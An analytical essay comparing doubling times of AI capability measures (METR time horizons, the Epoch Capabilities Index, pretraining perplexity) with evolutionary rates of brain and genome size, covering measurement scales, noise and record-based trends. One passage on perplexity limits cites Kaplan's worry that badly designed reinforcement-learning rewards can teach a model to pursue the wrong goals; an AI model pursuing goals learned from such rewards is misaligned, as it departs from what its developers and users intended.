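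The genome is the wrong choice for comparisons about intelligence, as Sharov and Gordon acknowledge. Their genome measure differs little between fish and mammals and not at all between mice and humans, which they attribute to animals' growing reliance on learning instead of inherited instructions. They estimated that brains had grown about 100 times as fast as genomes. Brain volume in the human lineage is a better match, though an imperfect proxy. It is closer to training compute than to the time horizon, because brain volume and compute are both physical quantities that may contribute to ability but do not measure it.

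Sharov and Gordon also objected to comparing evolution with one fast technology. They preferred broad measures of human progress, such as the number of scientific publications, which doubled every 15 years from 1900 to 1960, and the number of patents, which doubles about every 25 years. They estimated a doubling time of roughly 20 years for civilisation as a whole and thought this rate would probably hold. Genome length doubles only about 19 million times more slowly than that. Their forecast that computing would bring less revolutionary change than in the previous three decades now looks wrong, but they were right that evolution should be compared with something similar. AI is among the fastest-growing parts of the modern economy, so it should be compared with a fast-changing trait in a fast-changing lineage, which again makes the human brain the better choice. Gingerich's rates between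 single generations are more than a thousand times higher than his long-term rate, so even 3 million is not a minimum.

Counting generations instead of years shrinks the gap much further. The human brain took about 67,000 generations of 25 years each to double. If a generation of AI models lasts about as long as one doubling of the time horizon, the ratio falls from 3 million to 67,000. Shorter AI generations therefore account for a factor of only about 46. Most of the difference in speed comes from AI models improving more per generation.

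## Whether the quantity can be said to double

Dividing a doubling time for brain volume by one for AI time horizons gives a meaningful answer only if "twice as much" makes sense for both quantities. It makes sense for transistor counts, dollars and brain volume, but not for intelligence, because neither psychologists nor AI researchers have agreed on a scale for it.

### Four types of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physicists and psychologists to settle whether anyone could measure a human sensation, such as how loud a sound seems. The members argued for seven years without agreeing. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens answered that there are several kinds of measurement scale, which he sorted by how much the numbers can be changed without losing information.

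| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | What the numbers can show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Swapping labels, if different things keep different labels | Same or different | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | More or less | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a above zero | How one difference compares with another | Degrees Celsius |
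| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a above zero | How many times as much | Mass |

A quantity can be said to double only if it is measured on a ratio scale. If a mass goes from x to 2x, converting kilograms to pounds multiplies both numbers by a constant a, giving ax and 2ax, which is still a doubling. If a conversion also adds a nonzero constant b, the numbers become ax + b and 2ax + b, and their ratio is no longer 2. For example, when a day warms from 10 °C to 20 °C, the Celsius number doubles, but the Fahrenheit number rises from 50 to 68, or 36%. In kelvins, which start at absolute zero, the rise is less than 4%.

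A warming of 20 degrees Celsius is twice a warming of 10 degrees Celsius, and the ratio is the same in Fahrenheit. A quantity on an interval scale can therefore rise twice as fast as before, even though it cannot be said to double.

A transistor count has a true zero and only one sensible unit, the transistor. Dollars also have a true zero, but inflation reduces their value, so Nordhaus had to adjust his prices for it. IQ has no true zero, because test designers convert a person's rank in the population into a score, with the average set at 100 and each standard deviation at 15 points. So someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. If the designers had set the average at zero, the same two people would score 40 and −30.

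Stevens thought most of the scales psychologists used were only ordinal. Strictly, this ruled out even averages, but he tolerated them because they often led to useful results. Much of what AI researchers do with capability scores is also not strictly valid and has to be justified by its usefulness.

### Powers and logarithms

Even when a quantity has a true zero, its doubling time depends on which power of it people measure. If x grows as e^(rt) and doubles in time T, then xⁿ grows as e^(nrt) and doubles in time T/n. So x² doubles in half the time x takes, and the square root of x takes twice as long.

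If a brain grows without changing shape, its volume is proportional to the cube of its length, so volume doubles three times each time length doubles. Gingerich's fossils give a doubling time of 1.7 million years for volume, which would be about 2.5 million years for surface area and 5 million for length. The choice of measure also matters for chips. Halving the width of every line makes room for four times as many transistors, so transistor density doubles twice each time line width halves.

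One reason to measure brains by volume is that it tracks the amount of tissue and the energy needed to feed it. We have no similar reason to prefer one scale for ability. Abilities do not add the way transistor counts do, since two people who can each do school algebra are not equivalent to one person who can do twice as much mathematics.

Taking the logarithm of a quantity changes its growth more than raising it to a power does. If a quantity doubles at regular intervals, its logarithm rises in equal steps and has no constant doubling time. Conversely, using a steadily rising score as an exponent produces exponential growth. Two of the best-known measures of AI capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, are related in almost exactly this way.

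### Scores with a floor and a ceiling

Percentage scores have a true zero, so 40% is twice 20%, but a score cannot double again once it passes 50%. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The score had doubled four times in about 13 months. Only 1.3 more doublings are possible from 41.3%, and at the same pace the score would reach 100% in about four months.

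The same results give very different rates when someone counts failures, or the odds of success, which are the successes per failure.

| Quantity | October 2025 | November 2026 | Change | Doubling or halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects done well enough | 2.5% | 41.3% | 4.0 doublings | 3.2 months |
| Projects not done well enough | 97.5% | 58.7% | 0.7 halvings | 18 months |
| Odds of success | 0.026 | 0.70 | 4.8 doublings | 2.7 months |

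A client who pays for each finished project cares about the success rate, while a manager who must keep people on hand to redo failed work cares about the failure rate, which has fallen by less than half. The odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures, have no upper limit. While successes are rare, the odds nearly equal the success rate, so early progress on a hard benchmark can look exponential even though the score must eventually flatten because it cannot exceed 100%.

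Zero can also be the wrong baseline for a test score. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, and a model that guesses gets about 25%. Understanding AI gives scores of 32.4% for GPT-2 and 43.9% for GPT-3, a rise of about a third. But GPT-3's score was 2.6 times as far above the guessing level as GPT-2's.

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the exam, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% two years later. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't seen the answer key can't score much above 93%. This small gain therefore more than halved the gap between the best model's score and the practical ceiling, from 6.6 points to 2.8.

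Researchers can correct for both limits. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) subtracts the guessing rate from scores on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and divides the result by the difference between the best achievable score and the guessing rate. This corrects the zero and the ceiling of one test, but it cannot make a score proportional to ability. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that language models beat people on a reading-comprehension benchmark by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks.

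### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI gets around the ceilings by joining many tests into one scale. Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks, so a model that has nearly finished the easy ones can still improve on the hard ones. The method is item response theory, which test designers use to compare people who sat different exams. Written out in full, the S-shaped curve that relates a model's capability C to a benchmark's difficulty D is

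score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

The slope α describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A program searches for the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce all the known scores. Models tested on several benchmarks allow the program to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. If most models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the program gives the harder one a higher D. Epoch AI requires at least four results before it gives a model an index score.

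Rearranging the formula gives ln(odds) = α(C − D), where the odds are the score divided by the shortfall from 100%. Epoch AI's data on two models illustrate this for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

1. GPT-5 nano has an index score of 138.81 and gets 8% of the problems right, so its odds are 0.087.
2. GPT-5 mini has an index score of 141.96 and gets 19%, so its odds are 0.235, or 2.7 times as high.
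3. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is 0.99. Dividing it by the 3.15 points between the models gives α ≈ 0.31.
4. With that slope, a model would need an index score of about 147 to get half the problems right.

GPT-5 mini gets 2.4 times as many problems right as GPT-5 nano, but its index score is 2% higher. This pair illustrates the effect of rescaling. Epoch AI fits each curve to many models, since two are too few to be reliable.

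The 2% has no meaning, because only the difference C − D enters the formula. Adding 50 to every C and D changes no prediction, and nor does doubling every C and D while halving every α. The benchmark data therefore cannot determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Epoch AI set both by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 15% higher. With the same test results, GPT-5 would be 67% higher if the anchors were 30 and 50, and twice as high if they were 1 and 2.

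Changing the anchors does not affect comparisons of speed. In Epoch AI's series, the top score rose by 5.1 points in the 126 days from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Pro, and by 6.6 points in the next 133 days, to GPT-5.5 Pro. The second rise was 24% faster. This difference is too small to prove much, because the range for GPT-5.2 Pro alone covers four points.

Larger changes in slope are easier to trust. Epoch AI's acceleration study fitted separate lines to reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and to other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep on the ECI and two other measures. METR also compared slopes on the ECI and found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

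### Whether the index has sound intervals

These comparisons assume that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI writes that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. The assumption comes mostly from the S-shaped curve.

Suppose three models score 50%, 75% and 90% on a benchmark. Their odds are 1, 3 and 9, so the formula spaces them equally. Statisticians also use an S-shaped curve with a different shape at the top, 1 − e^(−e^z), where z replaces α(C − D). With that curve, the gap between the last two models is only 73% as large as the gap between the first two. With a curve based on the normal distribution, it is 90% as large. A trend that looks steady on one of these scales would seem to slow down on another.

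The choice of curve alone probably does not create a twofold or threefold acceleration, because each model's position depends on many benchmarks of different difficulty. Ho and colleagues also make no assumption about how capability changes over time, so their method does not force the index to rise in a straight line. The choice of benchmarks is a more serious problem. WeirdML showed no acceleration in Epoch AI's study, although that benchmark had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models on the tasks.

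To test for acceleration, Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's time horizons before fitting any trends. Without the logarithm, even steady doubling would have looked like acceleration.

### Whether a time horizon measures ability

METR's time horizon is a ratio scale of human working time. Zero minutes is a true zero, and a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task. But METR's formula for it is the ECI's formula with different letters. METR's curve, odds = (h / t)^β, becomes

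ln(odds) = β(ln h − ln t)

after taking logarithms. Here ln h, the logarithm of the model's horizon, takes the place of capability C, and ln t, the logarithm of the human time, takes the place of difficulty D. The horizon is therefore the exponential of a capability score. At roughly five index points to a doubling, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would be a 16-fold increase in the horizon. Test results alone cannot show whether ability is better represented by the horizon or by its logarithm, because both versions predict the same successes and failures.

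The horizon can arguably be said to double because its units come from outside the models. METR timed people, while Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from how models score on it. Hours also have a practical meaning, because employers pay for them. Someone who wants to know how long a job an AI agent can take on can read a doubled horizon as a doubling of that length.

The first argument against saying that AI ability doubles is that each doubling adds as much as everything before it. On METR's figures, the horizon went from 293 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 with Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that one release would have added more ability than all earlier AI research together. On a log scale, it was 1.3 of the roughly 14 doublings since GPT-2, which seems much closer to what happened. Transistor counts don't have this problem, because a chip with twice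 as many transistors really does have as many extra as the old chip had in total.

Human time also depends on the human. If newcomers were slower than experts by the same factor on every task, the choice between them would not change the doubling time, but the gap may widen as tasks get harder. Suppose a newcomer takes twice as long as an expert on a job that takes the expert one minute, and 20 times as long on a job that takes the expert 100 minutes. A curve through those two cases is

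newcomer's time = 2 × (expert's time)^1.5,

with both times in minutes. A horizon that doubled every 131 days in expert time would then double every 87 days in newcomer time. The numbers are invented, but they show that even a stopwatch does not fix the doubling time of ability.

Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that many people had misread METR's study as confirmation that AI would be able to replace most remote workers within five years. The doubling time is sound for the length of METR's tasks. Applying it to ability in general requires assuming that ability is proportional to task length, and METR's data do not favor that assumption over the alternatives.

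### Perplexity and its unknown floor

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed an older yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the score depends on the probabilities p it gave to the N tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ ln p.

If a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the log-perplexity is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers also call the log-perplexity "loss". They measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results.

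OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of its own code that the models never trained on. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce important new results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, they correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

Pachocki favors perplexity mainly because it keeps working as models improve. The benchmarks that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 had mostly reached their ceilings by GPT-4, while OpenAI has tracked loss for years. He credits falling loss with a series of new abilities, from writing coherent paragraphs to doing advanced mathematics, but grants that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

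Log-perplexity has a true zero, which means perfect prediction, but no model can reach it because human writing is not fully predictable. How much progress a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 represents depends on the lowest achievable value, which is unknown.

| Assumed floor | Distance above it, GPT-3.5 | Distance above it, model at 0.76 | Halvings of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.4 |
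| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 1.3 |

Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach its lower limit, while each small reduction brings a larger gain in intelligence. If so, equal reductions in loss do not represent equal gains in ability.

The rate at which loss falls does not depend on where its floor is. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 published models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Comparing these two rates is legitimate, but they measure how fast loss fell, not how fast ability improved.

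Loss per token also depends on how long the tokens are. Suppose one model splits a text into 250 tokens, with a loss of 0.90 on each, and another predicts the text equally well but splits it into 200 longer tokens. The total loss is 225 for both, but the second model's loss per token is 1.125. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the worry that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change.

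Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with OpenAI's tokens, and got 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies with different tokens could report loss per byte of text instead.

### Where perplexity and the index disagree

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not measure anything the model learns from reinforcement learning. To show how much it misses, he compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The figures come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his post.

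| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss, about five weeks of progress at OpenAI's pace before 2026. On Epoch AI's index they are 22 points apart, farther than the two models that anchor its scale. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

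The results for GPT-4.5 support both men's views. It had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. However, it beat GPT-4o by 10 points, and neither was a reasoning model, so lower loss did go with higher ability among models with similar later training. Pachocki had already listed this weakness of a loss limit, writing that reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity. According to thezvi, OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later training.

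Anthropic calculates its version of the index mostly from internal benchmarks, so outsiders cannot check it, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Training to the test can also inflate the index. Kaplan's two loss curves are not fully comparable either. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each company measures loss on its own data, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights.

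Developers can also manipulate loss if they have a reason to make it look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z, giving it a probability of zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice this trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. They still favour a limit on perplexity as part of a wider agreement, because it would slow development and the companies could improve the standard over time. Kaplan fears that the limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue the wrong goals. He prefers to combine several measures, including capability scores taken after all training.

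The measures have continued to disagree since OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in 2026. The ECI shows no matching break in its trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a model that predicts the next token better may gain less from a long chain of reasoning. They offer this only as a hypothesis, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports.

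## How the measured period and the choice of cases change the rate

Even a quantity that does double may have no single doubling time. In 1983 the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich compared 521 published rates of evolution and found that rates measured over longer intervals were generally lower. Biologists have since found the same pattern in DNA sequences, in body form and in the rate at which species multiply (Harmon, Pennell and colleagues, 2021, *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates*). Comparing seven years of AI progress with 550 million years of animal evolution therefore requires knowing how much of the difference in rate comes from the length of the interval.

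### Evolutionary rates over short and long intervals

Gingerich works in haldanes, or standard deviations per generation:

rate = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / (s · n).

Here ln x₁ and ln x₂ are the average log sizes in an older and a younger sample, s is the standard deviation of log size within a population, and n is the number of generations between the samples.

In Gingerich's series of fossil skulls from the human lineage, brain volume rose by 13.3 standard deviations in 127,600 generations, or about 0.0001 haldanes. He also calculated a rate for nearly every pair of the 98 dated levels, 4,747 rates in all, and extrapolated them to an interval of one generation. This gave 0.152 haldanes, about 1,500 times the first rate. At that speed, the whole increase would have taken 87 generations, or about 2,200 years.

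Nobody has measured the braincases of one population in successive generations, so the rate of 0.152 is inferred, and it depends heavily on how he prepared the data. With his standard deviation of 10%, a doubling of brain volume is 6.9 standard deviations, so each rate can be converted into a doubling time.

| Treatment of the fossils | Haldanes | Generations to gain 13.3 standard deviations | Doubling time |
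|---|---|---|---|
| Every dated level kept separate | 0.152 | 87 | 1,100 years |
| Grouped into 100,000-year intervals | 0.0091 | 1,500 | 19,000 years |
| Grouped and smoothed | 0.0032 | 4,200 | 54,000 years |
| One straight line through everything | 0.0001 | 127,600 | 1.7 million years |

The usual explanation for the gap is that evolution keeps changing direction. Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, simulated three populations that all change by 0.1 standard deviations every generation. One always grows, one alternately grows and shrinks, and one grows or shrinks at random. The table gives the net rate that an observer would typically calculate for each after different intervals.

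| Population | Over 1 generation | Over 100 generations | Over 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always grows | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moves at random | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Grows and shrinks in turn | 0.1 | 0.001 or less | 0.00001 or less |

Random steps partly cancel, so the net change grows only with the square root of time. When growth and shrinkage alternate, they cancel almost completely. The measured rate is independent of the interval only if the population keeps changing in the same direction.

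Laboratory mice behave much like these simulations. In an experiment that Gingerich reanalysed, the geneticist D. S. Falconer bred six lines of mice for large body size over 23 generations. They gained an average of 0.11 standard deviations a generation, and the rate was about the same measured over three generations as over one. In six control lines, where Falconer chose the parents at random, the apparent rate fell as the interval lengthened, almost as steeply as in the simulated population that alternates. The experiment also shows that animals can change at more than 0.1 haldanes for a while, at least when a breeder chooses the parents.

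The human lineage had long pauses as well as reversals. After grouping the skulls into 100,000-year intervals, Gingerich found four phases:

- From 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, brain size hardly changed.
- From 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago, it grew.
- From 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago, it again hardly changed.
- From 0.7 million to 10,000 years ago, it grew again.

If all the growth happened in the two growth phases, which together lasted 1.2 million years, brains doubled about every 600,000 years during those phases. The overall doubling time of 1.7 million years may therefore not describe any actual period in the series.

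The phases depend on the intervals chosen. With 50,000-year intervals, Gingerich could not tell the two growth phases from random change, and with 200,000-year intervals he could not tell the two pauses from it. The phase boundaries also overlap by several hundred thousand years. He searched the records of climate, other animals and human behaviour for an explanation of the turning points and found no simple one.

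### How much of the pattern is noise

Measurement error can also make short-term rates look high. O’Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, split a measured rate into two parts. If the true sizes are x₁ and x₂, the errors in measuring them are ε₁ and ε₂, and the time between them is t, then

measured rate = (x₂ − x₁)/t + (ε₂ − ε₁)/t.

If evolution is steady, the change grows in proportion to the time interval t, so its contribution to the measured rate is the same over any interval. The error does not grow with t, so its contribution is large over short intervals and shrinks over long ones.

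Gingerich had 233 skulls from 98 dated levels, or between two and three per level, so chance differences between skulls can look like evolution. Two skulls picked at random from a single unchanging population differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average. Neighbouring levels are typically 10,000 years, or 400 generations, apart. Over that gap, a difference of this size would give a rate of 0.0028 haldanes, 27 times the long-term rate, without any evolution. This is one reason to prefer the grouped data, for which he inferred a much lower rate.

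To test the idea, O'Meara and Beaulieu took published rates, separated each amount of change from its time interval, shuffled the amounts and divided them by the intervals again. This removed any biological link between time and change, yet the rates still fell in nearly the same way as the interval grew. In their largest data set, 5,886 comparisons of vertebrate body size, a curve fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation in rates, and curves fitted to the shuffled data explained 85.6%.

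The test cannot separate measurement error from real fluctuation. If a population's average body size fluctuates around a fixed value, the difference between any two dates is unrelated to the time between them, so shuffling would again change little. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, simulated populations under natural selection for a fixed best size, with no measurement error, and the rates still fell steeply as the measured period grew. They attribute the fall to plotting a ratio (the rate) against its own denominator (time). Their most telling evidence is that the rates also fell for changes in animals, mostly fish, within a single generation. Those changes cannot be evolution, which happens between generations.

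They report that the spread of time intervals alone explains over 99% of the differences between six data sets in how strongly rate and time are related, but the share drops to 39% without the body-size data.

Hansen (2024), in *Three modes of evolution?*, sees a biological pattern in the same kind of data. Changes in fossil series are as large over a hundred years as over a hundred thousand, and they start to accumulate like a random walk only over much longer spans. De Lisle and Svensson found no strong support for the particular stages he proposes, but they agree that body-size changes are largely unrelated to time except over the longest periods.

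The dispute affects how to interpret the brain data. If the one-generation rate was 0.152 haldanes, random steps of that size would typically have moved brain volume 54 standard deviations up or down in 127,600 generations. The observed change was 13.3 standard deviations, about a quarter of that, so something must have limited it. At the smoothed rate of 0.0032, random steps would have moved brain volume only about 1.1 standard deviations, so the observed change would need a persistent upward push.

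### Seven years, six decades and 550 million years

AI and chip trends do not reverse in the same way, because they follow the best case so far, which cannot get worse, but their pace does change. In OpenAI's record, training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, then every 3.4 months for about five years. Over the full 58 years, that is about 45 doublings, or one every 16 months, a rate that fits neither period.

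Popular accounts sometimes combine the growth rate from one period with the length of another. The news feature *How do you measure an AI boom?* says that Moore saw components double roughly every year and that his law held up for more than 50 years. If the number of components on a chip had doubled every year from 50 in 1965, it would have reached 56 quadrillion by 2015, nearly four million times as many as NVIDIA's P100 had in 2016.

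O'Meara and Beaulieu recommend comparing rates over equal intervals. They cite a study of bird extinctions that used 100-year windows throughout and, contrary to expectation, did not find the highest rate in the present. A comparison of this kind is roughly possible between AI and chips. Training compute has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, which is 5.3 times as often as components per chip have doubled since 1975. Because AI is a young technology, the fairer comparison is with the early years of the chip industry, 1959 to 1975, when components doubled every year. Training compute has doubled only 2.3 times as often as that.

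Fossil dates are typically uncertain by about 100,000 years, so fossil rates cannot be measured over equal intervals. *Analyzing Disparity and Rates of Morphological Evolution with Model-Based Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* even states that rates of change cannot be compared across different time intervals. A range is still possible. METR's time horizon has doubled every 196.5 days since 2019. That is 3 million times as fast as brain volume doubled over the whole fossil series, but only about 2,100 times as fast as the unsmoothed one-generation rate implies. The larger ratio is relevant to how long evolution took to produce the human brain. The smaller one, if it is real at all, concerns how fast selection could change brains over a few dozen generations, and the fossils include no lineage that kept up that rate.

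Noise affects short AI trends. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that of GPT-5.2, which had held the record for only two months. Those two models alone give a doubling time of two months. But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that the change between them could have been anything from a slight decline to 3.5 doublings. Over the 35 months from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the same interval gives a doubling time between about 105 and 165 days. Lee concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

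### Whether AI progress has sped up

METR's doubling time is shorter for models since 2023 than for the whole series since 2019. Harmon and colleagues considered whether evolution might also be speeding up towards the present, but doubted it because high rates appear over short intervals throughout the fossil record. An equivalent check for AI is whether a steady rate predicts later results as well as a changing one.

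Epoch AI ran such a check in April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score and a score on WeirdML. One was a single straight line, another was a line that could bend once, and a third used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The other five bent upwards in different ways, and the most extreme reached infinity at a finite date.

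A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a simpler one, so Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its error over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also checked whether dropping any single observation would change the ranking.

The separate lines predicted best on every measure except WeirdML, and they showed both a one-time jump for reasoning models and a steeper slope. Several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study supports an acceleration but doesn't establish the new rate. The split also doesn't isolate a single change, because around the same time developers began to use more computation for each answer and more reinforcement learning.

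A single straight line predicted WeirdML results best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not recently trained for. Its record from before reasoning models is also short, so it might not show a change of pace.

A measured speed-up also depends on the earlier period chosen for comparison. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* puts the speed-up at Anthropic since October 2025 at 1.9-fold on Anthropic's version of the ECI, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveat that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the usual rate were a quarter higher than the one METR measured for the earlier period, the speed-up would be 1.5-fold.

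The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7, and it rose to 1.9 when METR added models that Anthropic had not released. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. Including unreleased models brings the series closer to what Anthropic can do. The comparison is fair only if the older models are also dated from when the company first had them, because switching from release dates to internal dates would itself look like progress.

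### Records, lineages and typical cases

The best-known figures for AI, chips and the largest animal brain all come from tracking records. Epoch AI and METR normally count only models that beat every earlier one, in 1975 Moore counted components on the most complex chips, and Hanson used the largest brains. Gingerich instead followed a single broad lineage, including its pauses and slight decline at the end.

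A record can rise even when the average stays the same. Suppose many species start at the same body size and each then changes by a step of 0.1 standard deviations per generation, up or down at random. Gingerich (2001) uses this model for mammals and notes that after t generations, 95% of species lie within 1.96 · √t steps of the starting size. The upper end of that range therefore keeps rising.

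For mammals, whose body mass has a standard deviation of about 15%, a doubling of mass takes 46 steps. The upper edge therefore doubles after about 560 generations, again after about 1,700 more, and a third time after about 2,800 more. Anyone who plotted only the largest species would see strong growth that gradually slowed, and might look for an advantage in being large, although the model includes none.

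In the 1990s, the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea called this a passive trend, and called a trend driven when lineages tend to increase. Passive trends often start near a lower limit. A mammal can hardly be smaller than the least shrew, at 3 grams, so species that start small have more room to grow than to shrink. The average can then rise too, although an individual lineage well above the limit is as likely to shrink as to grow.

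McShea proposed ways to tell passive trends from driven ones. In a passive trend, the minimum size stays the same and descendants are smaller than their ancestors about as often as they are larger, whereas in a driven trend the whole range shifts and most descendants are larger. Genomes look partly passive by this standard, because the smallest microbes in Sharov's data still have living counterparts, even though the largest functional genomes are nearly a thousand times as long as theirs. Growth could still have been driven in some branches, such as the one that led to mammals.

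AI progress looks driven, meaning that the bottom of the range is moving as well as the top. The price of a given level of performance is falling, so cheap models are improving along with expensive ones. Epoch AI also repeated its study with the successive main models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. This is close to following lineages, and it led to the same broad conclusions as the study of record-setting models.

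More frequent releases can still make a record series look faster. Suppose developers improve their models at a constant rate but move from one release a year to one a month. The best public model would go from being six months behind their latest work, on average, to two weeks behind. A day-by-day chart of the best public model would show more than five months of extra progress during the change, although the developers had not sped up. In one version of its data, Epoch AI dealt with this by drawing a sloping line between records instead of holding the old score until the next release.

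Gingerich's lineage is also a selected case. He left out *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*, two species that kept small brains until well into the last million years, because they lie far from the line that leads to modern people. That is reasonable for a study of how our brains grew. But researchers know which line to follow only because it ended in a large brain, so its doubling time of 1.7 million years is weak evidence of how brains evolve in general.

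Choosing test tasks is another way of choosing cases. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that because evaluators rely on tasks a computer can mark, their samples are biased towards clear-cut work.

### Years or generations

J. B. S. Haldane, after whom Gingerich named the haldane, wrote in 1949 that if evolution depends on selection, the generation seems a more suitable unit of time than the year. Selection acts on differences within a living population, and over the same period a species that breeds every year goes through 25 times as many generations as one that breeds every 25 years.

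Lewin and Eyre-Walker (2025), in *Estimates of the Mutation Rate per Year*, compared direct estimates of mutation rates for 133 species from many groups of organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Species with longer generations had fewer mutations a year, which helps to explain why their DNA also changes more slowly.

The unit of time can change the shape of a trend as well as its speed. In Sharov's trend, genome length doubles every 338 million years from microbes to mammals, a constant rate in calendar time. If early microbes divided once a day, one doubling took them about 120 billion generations. For mammals that breed once a year, it took 338 million generations. Measured in generations, the rate of doubling therefore rises more than 300-fold.

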